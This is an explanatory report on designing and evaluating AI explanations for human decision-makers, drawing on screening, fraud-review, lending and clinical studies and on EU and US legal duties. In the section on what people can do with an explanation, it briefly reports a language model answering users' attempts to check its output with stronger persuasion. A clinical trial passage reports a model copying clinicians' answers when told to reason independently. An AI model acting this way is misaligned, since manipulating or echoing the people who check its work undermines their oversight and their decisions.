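After choosing what the explanation will contain, a team has to decide which cases a person will see, whether that person judges before seeing the model's advice, when the explanation appears, how long it takes to read, and what the person can do next. Each choice has a drawback, usually that decisions take longer or that people ignore good advice.

### Which cases reach a person

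A model can clear a case without a person, decide how many people review it, or refer a case that people would have let through. The best evidence on such routing comes from breast screening, where two radiologists often read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial in which software sent high-risk examinations to two radiologists and the rest to one. About 90% went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, with a 44% lower reading workload. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The software also advised the radiologists, so the trial can't show how much of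 the gain came from routing.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a more cautious arrangement at 12 German sites. The software tagged 59% of the examinations in the AI group as normal, but radiologists still read them, in a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for unclassified ones. The radiologists found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations, out of 1,679 in the whole group. A programme that let the software clear these examinations would therefore skip more than half of the examinations but miss about 1% of the cancers it now finds. It would also no longer find out when the software was wrong, unless it sent a random sample of the cleared examinations to a radiologist.

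The obvious way to route decisions is by the model's confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) calculated how well one such rule would have done on a set of visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the person's. It would have got 69.5% right, compared with 60.5% for the 20 people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The calculation was made afterwards from those same people's answers, so a team would need to test its own threshold on new cases.

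*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers people and models that are calibrated, meaning that of the orders they rate 80% likely to be fraudulent, 80% are. It shows that any rule for combining their judgments that uses only their stated probabilities, and doesn't always side with the same party, will in some settings do worse than the weaker of the two. The only exception is a rule that sides with one party unless the other is certain.

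For example, suppose an analyst and a model both assess two batches of 60 orders. In the first batch, the analyst gives every order an 80% chance of being fraudulent. The model is certain, correctly, that 40 are fraudulent. It gives each of the other 20 a 40% chance, and 8 of them are fraudulent. In the second batch, the analyst and the model swap roles. If each calls an order fraudulent when its estimate is above 50%, each alone gets 100 of the 120 orders right. Siding with whichever is more confident gets only 96 right, because the more confident one is usually wrong when they disagree.

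The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every possible setting, but a merchant operates in only one. It can count who was right in past disputes and use that record to route new cases. It should also ask what its people know. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that loan officers added more profit beyond an AI's recommendations where decisions used more soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to record as data. A case the model is uncertain about is worth sending to a person only if that person can find out something the model lacks.

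### Judging before seeing the advice

People tend to move towards advice whether or not it is good. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' assessments before and after they saw an AI's. On average, the experts moved about halfway towards the AI's assessment, so one who first said 20% and then saw 40% would typically have settled near 30%. They did this whether the advice would improve or worsen their answer, and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

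One response is to make people commit to a judgement first. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance and gets people to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and requiring people to propose an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three alternatives to showing AI advice immediately. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation right away, while others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then revise.

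When the AI was wrong, people named the right ingredient in 27% of answers under cognitive forcing, compared with 8% when the advice appeared immediately. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing undid only part of the harm. Across all questions, there was no real difference in accuracy (57% with forcing and 56% without), which implies that forcing lowered accuracy when the AI was right. A rough calculation puts accuracy in those cases at 67% with forcing and 72% without. By these estimates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. It could still be worthwhile with a better model if following bad advice does much more damage than rejecting good advice.

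Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from them. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so their experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a simple delay.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made such bias worse. Sánchez's review suggests why the results vary. Diagnostic errors come from missing knowledge about as often as from biased thinking, and a pause doesn't supply missing knowledge.

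Judging before seeing the AI's suggestion can also make people reluctant to change their minds. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out, then showed them an AI's suggestion and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI alone. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched 34% of the time if it was wrong and only 48% if it was right. They were less likely to switch if they had spent longer on their first choice.

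The order can matter for the model as well as the person. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a preprint by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a study in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases with a language model. The model gave its opinion either before or after theirs, then wrote a comparison of the two. Accuracy averaged 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, which was not a significant difference. Clinicians with conventional resources averaged 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%.

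But the model tended to copy the clinician's answer, even though the researchers had told it to reason independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a check of 58 cases. The model's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A designer who wants an independent second opinion should withhold the person's answer from the model until the model has given its own.

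The German screening software shows radiologists its finding after they have made their own judgment, but only in the cases where this is most likely to matter. Radiologists first read each examination with no AI help except the "normal" tags. If they find nothing suspicious but the software classifies the examination as highly suspicious, an alert marks the region and prompts them to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts in 260,739 examinations, fewer than one in a hundred, and accepted 1,077. Of those, 204 led to a cancer diagnosis, about 12% of all the cancers in the AI group. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Rejected alerts often lead to no further tests, so it's harder to know how many of them were also cancers.

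Eisemann and colleagues estimate that AI support raised cancer detection by 17.6%. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so this estimate depends on a statistical correction for who read the images and how the AI had rated them. Without the correction, the difference was only about 8%. The software's maker employed at least one of the authors.

### Always, on request, or only in some cases

Cohen and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction before showing them an explanation, to find out what the explanation adds. The 27 participants, master's students in science and engineering, solved up to 16 visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They first answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was a heatmap for half of the experiment and a paragraph by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet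 for the other half. Students earned money for each correct answer and knew that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made students slightly more confident but no more accurate. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after they saw the explanation.

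With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The students had also committed to an answer twice before they saw the explanation. But in a follow-up, 80 students saw the AI's answer either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities, and the additions again made no significant difference. The result depends on the task, though. On written logic questions from the American law school admission test, explanations by a language model raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, well above the AI's own 60%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can compare a written argument directly with a written question, but have to translate a paragraph about a visual pattern back into shapes.

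Showing explanations only on request may be a sensible way to save time if they often add nothing, but people may not ask for the ones that would change their decisions. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers and decide how a private lender would allocate real $10,000 loans. Chan's pre-registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), planned to recruit 2,500 people online. Each participant saw two borrowers, one of whom an AI had rated as high risk. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, and others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid.

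*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to want the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This gap faded when Chan hid the borrowers' race and gender or described the explanation as purely financial. These participants seem to have avoided the explanation because they didn't want to learn that a profitable recommendation was biased. Seeing it could well have changed their decisions, because people who learned that race and gender had raised the risk rating were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally.

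In Chan's other experiment, fairness was not at issue, and people still undervalued explanations. Participants judged a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether that gap was the reason. Then they learned privately that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, since it would show whether the label rested on a misunderstanding, yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan explained the logic to them.

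These were online participants with about a dollar at stake. Real loan officers have larger bonuses, but also supervisors and legal duties, so the effect could be larger or smaller for them. Still, the results are a reason not to hide an explanation behind a button when it might reveal something unwelcome. The screen should show it by default, or the organisation should also send it to a reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on the loan. An explanation may be useful even if few people click the button to see it. Surveys tend to overstate the demand for explanations, because people who are offered one tend to accept it as though it took no effort to use, as *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) points out.

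The button in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment worked differently because it hid the recommendation as well as the explanation, so people had to start thinking about the meal themselves. If only the explanation is hidden, people can just accept the recommendation.

A third option is to show the explanation when the model recommends a different action from the one the person would choose. That is also when people are willing to read it. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of people missed it. All of them had already chosen the answer the AI suggested.

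If a system shows explanations only when the analyst and the model disagree, it will never show one when both make the same mistake. Also showing explanations for a small random sample of agreements would at least reveal how often this happens.

The screen can also flag a case without giving an answer. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes an experiment in which signals prompted game players to think carefully about a move. The signals improved that move less than telling players what to do, but led to better play afterwards. Flagging therefore suits work where the person's skill matters beyond the current case.

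### How long it takes to read

Spillner and colleagues gave people the same kind of information, the importance of each feature, in three formats. Compared with no explanation, coloured highlights in the data table roughly doubled the time people took over their final choice, a bar chart tripled it, and a written description quadrupled it. The slower formats were also more persuasive, but not more helpful. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read the text switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. (The text and charts came from a later round of the study with a different model, so format may not explain the whole difference.)

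In *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations for very small screens, structured explanations added less than half as much time as unstructured ones. People were no more satisfied when the display adapted to the situation than when they had no explanation, and they preferred structured explanations that were always visible.

People who spend time reading an explanation may spend less time on the case. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eyes of people reviewing an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. Explanations drew their gaze away from the plan but did not significantly change their acceptance of the advice or their confidence. Highlights inside the case record avoid some of this problem because people have to look at the evidence to see them.

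Before building anything, a team can calculate how much reading time an explanation will add. If it takes 20 seconds to read, showing it for every order in a daily queue of 400 adds more than two hours a day. Showing it only for the 60 orders where the analyst and the model disagree adds 20 minutes.

### What the person can do with it

An explanation can't improve a decision if the screen makes the better action difficult. If accepting the advice takes one click and overriding it takes a written justification, people in a hurry will accept it. A fairer design would require a short reason in both cases, perhaps only for a random sample of decisions.

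An escalation button is not enough on its own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people became less willing to suspend judgement when AI advice was available. Paying them for accuracy made them more willing, but still less so than people without advice. An analyst who sees a score may therefore approve or decline an order that they would otherwise have sent to a senior colleague.

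Alternatively, the system can escalate cases automatically when they meet a defined condition. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, radiologists didn't see the AI's results. Examinations above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected them. The merchant could likewise automatically escalate orders that the analyst approves despite a high score. Each escalation takes ten minutes of senior time, so the threshold should be based on the payoffs.

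Letting people question the model allows them to ask about the one thing that puzzles them, but a language model may respond with persuasion. Harvard Business School AI Institute points to research on "persuasion bombing", in which a model responded to professionals' attempts to check its output with stronger attempts to persuade them. It is safer to let people inspect or change something. *AI Watchdog* cites a system that broke data analysis into steps and assumptions that users could edit, which helped them verify and steer the result. Similarly, a fraud analyst's questions should bring up a delivery record or a new score with one input changed, rather than another paragraph of argument.

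### What the law requires

Some explanations exist because the law requires them, and these often have a different reader. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. Under Article 86, a person significantly harmed by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the organisation for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

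The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Credit scoring of individuals is on the high-risk list, but that entry exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. It would cover a bank's credit model but probably not the merchant's fraud model.

European data protection law gives people a right to information about automated decisions. In case C-203/22, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a mathematical formula or a description of every step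 would not be. If a company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court has to weigh the competing interests.

Adding a person doesn't necessarily remove this duty. The same court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Over-reliance can therefore have legal as well as practical consequences.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse-action notice, generally within 30 days. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

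These duties partly match what refused applicants want. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) saw an explanation as the basis for an appeal and a way to find errors in their data. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) reports that counterfactuals are generally unpopular, but that customers view them more favorably after a refusal.

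A loan officer can't use any of this to judge whether the model is right about the applicant. A notice that gives the reason as "income too low for the amount requested" can be lawful and still not help the officer spot a wrong score. Seeing twenty similar past loans with their outcomes might help the officer a great deal, but those loans aren't the reasons for the refusal, and their records may contain other customers' data. An interface can meet the letter of Article 14, with a tool for interpreting each output and an override button, and still give explanations that make people more likely to accept bad advice.

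A team should therefore design two explanations and draw both from the same record. The officer sees the first while making the decision, and the team judges it by its effect on decisions. The applicant receives the second afterwards, and it has to state accurately what determined the outcome. If the officer overrode the model or relied on information that wasn't in its input, a list of the model's top features would misstate the reasons. The screen has to collect the officer's reasons during the decision, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them a month later.

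## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

Once the explanation is ready, the team has to find out whether people decide better with it. The direct test is to have them make the decision with and without the explanation and compare the payoffs. This takes a lot of skilled people's time, so researchers and companies often run quicker tests first, and some never run the direct one.

### Three levels of evaluation

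In 2017, the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim divided tests of explanations into three levels, and researchers still use their terms. In a *functionally grounded* test, a program measures some property of the explanation, such as its faithfulness to the model, without involving people. In a *human-grounded* test, lay people do a simplified task, often just guessing the model's output. In an *application-grounded* test, the intended users do the real task.

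Like the faithfulness checks described earlier, tests that don't involve people can rule out an explanation, but they can't show that it would help an analyst make better decisions.

Tests on lay people are popular because they are cheap. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) recruited 200 people online at $2 each for one experiment in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. But both the people and the task may differ from the real ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should; 20 used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. The dermatology study by Xu and colleagues suggests that novices can be a poor stand-in for professionals, since its results differed between lay people and doctors.

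Using real professionals doesn't guarantee a useful test either. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which five anaesthetists used records of past operations to look for patients at risk of low blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with a model's predictions and explanations than with their own knowledge alone. Nobody saw the predictions without the explanations, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

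### Guessing tasks and opinions

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether a simplified evaluation leads to the same conclusions as a realistic one. In their first experiment, people saw 24 photographs of meals, each with its true fat content, and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge that fat made up more than a given share of the meal. The AI's explanation was a set of four similar meals for half of the photographs and a list of the main ingredients it had recognised for the other half. The AI was right 75% of the time.

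In the second experiment, people saw the same photographs with the AI's recommendation and had to judge the fat content themselves. They trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, whereas people doing the guessing task had trusted and preferred the similar meals. But they were better at recognising the AI's errors when they saw the similar meals. A team that chose the explanation these people preferred would therefore have let more errors through.

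The reversal probably occurs because people who have to predict the AI's answer must pay attention to the explanation, while people judging a meal can ignore it. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that asking people to think aloud has a similar effect, because it makes them work harder than they otherwise would. Think-aloud interviews can show why an explanation confuses people, but they don't measure how much it helps.

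This study covered one topic and used a simulated AI, so it shows only that a guessing task can mislead. The task is still a sensible test when predicting the model is part of the job, as it may be for a developer.

### Two experiments on the same fraud queue

The two fraud-review experiments both used professional analysts and real orders, yet they reached different conclusions about explanations. The same three analysts took part in both, and the second experiment used orders they had not seen before. Amarasinghe and colleagues made the following changes to the earlier design by Jesus and colleagues:

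| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent orders | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Percent Dollar Regret and decision time |
| Possible actions | Approve, decline | Approve, decline, escalate |
| Conditions (arms) | Data only, model score, three explanation methods | The same five, plus random and irrelevant explanations |
| Orders per arm | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |

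In the first experiment, the model's score made analysts faster but much less accurate than with the data alone. Adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy but slowed them somewhat. Jesus and colleagues found the accuracy gain statistically significant and attributed it to the explanations. Even if they are right, the success is modest, because the explanations mostly restored accuracy that the score had reduced, and the merchant could also have restored it by hiding the score.

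The second experiment added two placebo explanations, which looked like the real ones but had no useful content. One listed features picked at random. The other listed features that could hardly matter, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or the last two digits of the buyer's internet address. If analysts had improved equally with real explanations and placebos, the improvement would have come from having something extra on the screen.

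The table gives the results. Regret is the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, so lower is better.

| Arm | Regret (%) | Seconds per order | Accuracy (%) | Escalated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5 | 79 | 76.6 | 5.9 |
| Model score | 8.9 | 51 | 82.2 | 2.2 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67 | 81.9 | 3.2 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 66 | 80.9 | 2.8 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6 | 58 | 83.2 | 2.6 |
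| Score and random features | 9.0 | 56 | 82.7 | 1.2 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62 | 81.2 | 1.6 |

The score saved analysts an average of about 28 seconds per order. About 22 of those seconds came from escalations, which fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of orders and each count as an extra 600 seconds, so the analysts themselves were only slightly quicker. The score also raised accuracy significantly but hardly changed regret, because analysts caught about as much fraud as before and mainly improved by blocking fewer genuine orders, a mistake that costs less than missing fraud.

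None of the three explanation methods significantly changed regret or accuracy compared with the score alone, but TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower. LIME had the highest accuracy of any arm and the highest regret. Analysts who saw it blocked 8% of genuine orders, compared with 12% for those who saw just the score, but they caught 39% of the fraud instead of 49%. These differences could be due to chance, but a team that looked only at accuracy would have picked LIME.

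The placebos did no worse than the real explanations. Regret with random features was 9.0%, lower than with any of the three real methods. Because the real explanations produced no gain, the two placebo arms mostly confirm that the content made no measurable difference. Placebo arms are much more useful when real explanations appear to work, as in the hotel-review experiment, where random highlights produced seven of the ten points of improvement.

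The analysts could tell that something was wrong with the placebos. They rated the quality of the information far lower, even though the order data and score were the same as before. A placebo that people recognize as wrong is an imperfect control, because they may ignore it but still be persuaded by a convincing real explanation. A better placebo might be the explanation for a different but similar-looking order. It should be used only on past orders, since a misleading explanation in live review could lead an analyst to reject a real customer's purchase.

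### Confidence without improvement

Analysts also rated how sure they were of each decision. They were sure 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Regret rose in the same order. The differences in regret may be noise, but higher confidence clearly did not mean a better explanation. Nor did analysts escalate fewer orders, which a merchant would hope to see if the extra confidence were real.

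Part of the rise in confidence may have come from practice. The experiment tested the data alone first, then the score, then each explanation method in turn, with the placebos last. Analysts who had already reviewed several hundred orders would probably feel surer whatever was on the screen. But their confidence fell again with the placebos, so practice can't explain all of the rise. The order also affects decision times. Among the explanation methods, TreeSHAP came first and its decisions were the slowest, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts got better at ignoring explanations as they went along.

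Because there were only three analysts, the researchers randomly assigned orders, rather than analysts, to the experiment's arms. The three were the partner company's entire fraud analyst staff, so the result may describe that team well, but it is weak evidence of how other analysts would react. At least some of the three checked the explanations against the data more carefully than they might have at work. They also received no feedback during the experiment, whereas in their normal jobs they regularly learn which orders they got wrong. With feedback, they might have learned when to use the explanations.

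### What the fraud experiments could not detect

At a 15% fraud rate, only about 75 of the 500 orders are fraudulent, so the share of fraud that analysts catch in each arm is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. The ten-point difference between LIME and the score alone could therefore easily be due to chance, although a real drop of that size would seriously harm the merchant.

The uncertainty is also large in dollar terms. Under the payoffs set out earlier, a $100 order has a possible revenue of $400 if it is genuine, and 85% of orders are. The average possible revenue is therefore $340, so one percentage point of regret is worth about $3.40. Regret was 2.7 points higher with LIME than with the score alone, or about $9 per order, and the experiment couldn't distinguish even a difference of this size from zero. By contrast, 15 seconds of an analyst's time at $30 an hour costs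 about 12 cents.

The experiment gives the merchant no reason to add any of the three explanation methods, and all three average results were in the wrong direction. But it couldn't rule out an improvement in regret worth many times the reading time. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they conclude that the explanations reduced business value because they slowed analysts down without improving decisions.

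It's also hard to say exactly why the two experiments disagree. The first used an artificial mix of orders, but that can't explain the difference by arithmetic alone. If we apply the second experiment's error rates to a mix in which half the orders are fraudulent, accuracy is about 65% with the data alone, 69% with the score, and 64% to 65% with the real explanations. In the first experiment, by contrast, the score lowered accuracy and the explanations raised it again.

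The analysts may have behaved differently because there was more fraud than they expected, or because they couldn't escalate. The difference could also be due to chance, since accuracy measured on 200 orders is uncertain by about six points either way. The second experiment changed several parts of the design at once, so it can't show how much each change mattered. Whatever the cause, an experiment is a poor basis for choosing an explanation if its mix of cases and available actions differ from what users face at work.

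### Measuring reliance

If a test finds a gain in accuracy, the next thing to find out is how people achieved it. Suppose the model recommends one of two actions and is right in a share *p* of cases. Let *A* be the share of correct recommendations that people follow, and *O* the share of wrong recommendations that they override. Then

Accuracy = *pA* + (1 − *p*)*O*

Under-reliance is 1 − *A*, and over-reliance is 1 − *O*. An explanation can raise accuracy by helping people tell good advice from bad, which would raise *A* or *O* without lowering the other. If the model is usually right, an explanation can also raise accuracy just by making people follow the model more often, which raises *A* but lowers *O*.

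Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) reported the two rates separately in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether a car's advertised price was reasonable or too high. A language model gave its own verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
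|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Followed wrong advice | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Explanations therefore raised adherence by 4.7 points when the advice was right and by 2.3 points when it was wrong. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The effects may still have differed, though. Only a quarter of the advice was wrong, and the true change in how often people overrode it could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 4.

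Accuracy rose by about 3 points but stayed below 70%, and anyone who had copied the model's answers would have scored 75%. Reporting only the gain would make the explanations look like a success.

Mishra and colleagues also tested a display that showed separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. Both verdicts came from the same language model, so they were hardly independent. People treated agreement between them as a sign that the combined advice was correct, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised adherence to correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but also cut the overriding of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing.

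A convenient summary is the gap between how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice, or *A* − (1 − *O*). People who ignore the quality of the advice have a gap of zero, however much they trust the model. In the car experiment, the gap was 9.9 points without explanations and 12.3 with them. The improvement could be due to chance, and both gaps are small.

These rates still mix people who used the advice with people who would have reached the same answer anyway. If participants answer once before they see the advice, researchers can separate the two. Raees and Papangelis describe a pair of measures for this:

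- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave a first answer in this way. But answering first can itself change how people use advice, as it did in the experiments on cognitive forcing. A team whose live system shows the advice immediately should do the same in its main test and collect first answers only from a separate group.

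A recommendation and its explanation can also differ in correctness. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of text and image explanations with 85 doctors and medical students, found that an explanation's effect depended on whether its correctness matched that of the AI's advice. If experts can grade the explanations, the team should report results for all four combinations of correct and incorrect advice and explanations.

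### How accurate the model has to be

Suppose an explanation improves decisions by *g* points when the advice is right and worsens them by *h* points when it is wrong. Its average effect is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*h*

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *h* ÷ (*g* + *h*).

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, provide numbers for this calculation. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 cases each and asked them to choose the right drug from five options. The students divided 100 percentage points among the options and earned more for putting more points on the correct drug. They then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, which was right in about 73% of cases, and could revise their answers. About half also saw the model's reasons.

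When the advice was right, explanations raised the average probability assigned to the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When the advice was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. Explanations therefore improve the average only if the advice is right more than about 44% of the time (4.9 ÷ 11.2). In the abstract of an earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, the effects were 4.3 and 4.6 points, which would raise that threshold to about 52%. The main table in that draft already had 6.3 and 4.9, so those figures are probably better.

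Here is what each pair of figures implies for an ordinary mix of cases, where the model is right 80% of the time, and for a band of hard cases where it is right only 40% of the time:

| | Gain 6.3, loss 4.9 | Gain 4.3, loss 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect at 80% accuracy | +4.1 points | +2.5 points |
| Effect at 40% accuracy | −0.4 points | −1.0 points |
| Break-even accuracy | 44% | 52% |

The same explanation can therefore help on average but do slight harm in the hard cases. Suppose 80 of every 100 cases are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while the other 20 are hard and it gets 40% right, for an overall accuracy of 80%. With the first pair of figures, hiding explanations in the hard cases would raise the average for the whole queue by less than a tenth of a point, which may not justify the effort.

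But many systems, like the merchant's, settle the easy cases automatically and send people only the hard ones. For those people, only accuracy on the hard cases matters, so a test on a mix of all cases would give the wrong answer.

The break-even point is a rough guide, because it could be as low as 19% or as high as 62% if the true gain and loss were at opposite ends of their 95% intervals. The students also knew that the model was right more than 70% of the time. With a model that was usually wrong, they would presumably have learned to discount its reasons.

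The break-even point also depends on the payoffs. If a point lost by following wrong advice matters three times as much as a point gained by following right advice, the 4.9-point loss counts as 14.7, and the model has to be right 70% of the time to break even.

The point also varies between tasks. The used-car experiment implies about 33%, and the comparison of written reasons with bare predictions in the dermatology study gave 58%. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, in which misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy and correct ones brought no significant gain. If the true gain were zero, explanations would do harm on average unless the model were always right. A team therefore has to estimate *g* and *h* with its own users.

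Average results can hide which people explanations harm. Among students in the Chinese experiment whose first choice was correct, explanations of wrong advice cut the probability they assigned to the right drug from 35.7% to 21.3%. Among those whose first choice was wrong, explanations of right advice raised it from 74.6% to 88.4%. Khanna and colleagues also found that wrong advice did the most harm to skilled students who were unsure of themselves, though this finding comes from an exploratory analysis that split students into four groups. Giving explanations only to people who say they are uncertain could therefore harm some of the most skilled.

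Showing probabilities didn't clearly prevent explanations of wrong advice from doing harm. The loss from these explanations was 6.6 points when the advice gave probabilities, such as "70% B, 30% A", and 3.1 points when it named only one drug. Khanna and colleagues argue that the explanations turned the model's stated doubt into false certainty. They may be right, but the difference between the two losses is small relative to its margin of error. It is safer to conclude that explanations still need to be tested on wrong advice when the model gives probabilities.

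### A checklist for the test

The examples again come from the fraud queue, and most of the steps apply to any decision with a known payoff.

1. **Arms.** Use at least three: the score alone, the score with the explanation, and the score with a plausible placebo. Add an arm with only the order data if nobody has shown that the score itself helps.

2. **Base rates.** Draw orders at random from those analysts actually review, using past orders whose true status is known. It's tempting to add extra cases where the model is wrong, because they provide the most information about over-reliance. If the model is right 90% of the time, only 40 of 400 decisions show whether people catch its errors. But analysts who meet far more errors than usual may become more suspicious, and reweighting the results afterwards won't undo that. For the main test, it's better to keep the real mix and review more orders.

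3. **Payoffs.** Fix the cost of each mistake before anyone sees the results, and give analysts the same goals and actions as they have at work. If managers disagree about the costs, calculate the result at both ends of the range they would defend. Report decision time, adherence to correct advice and overriding of wrong advice next to the total cost. Ratings of trust and confidence can go in an appendix.

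4. **Sample size.** Work from the rarest event that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in fraud caught from 49% to 39%, each arm needs about 380 fraudulent orders, or roughly 2,500 orders in all. At a minute each, that's about 42 hours of review per arm. The number of people matters separately. In the car experiment, 120 people with explanations and 120 without were enough to detect a difference of 3.7 points in accuracy. Detecting 2 points would have taken about 410 in each group. For a cost measure, which a few large orders can dominate, the team can draw random samples from past decisions to see how much the result varies.

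5. **Learning effects.** Don't run the arms in the same order for everyone. Three analysts can rotate through them like this:

| | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | Score only | Explanation | Placebo |
| Analyst 2 | Explanation | Placebo | Score only |
| Analyst 3 | Placebo | Score only | Explanation |

Each arm then comes first, second and third once, so practice affects them about equally. With six analysts, the other three can use the remaining sequences, so that no arm usually follows the same other arm. The first 50 or so orders in each block should count as practice and be left out of the results. If analysts normally get feedback on their mistakes, they should also get it after the practice orders, since an explanation that looks useless on the first day may become useful once they know when it is reliable.

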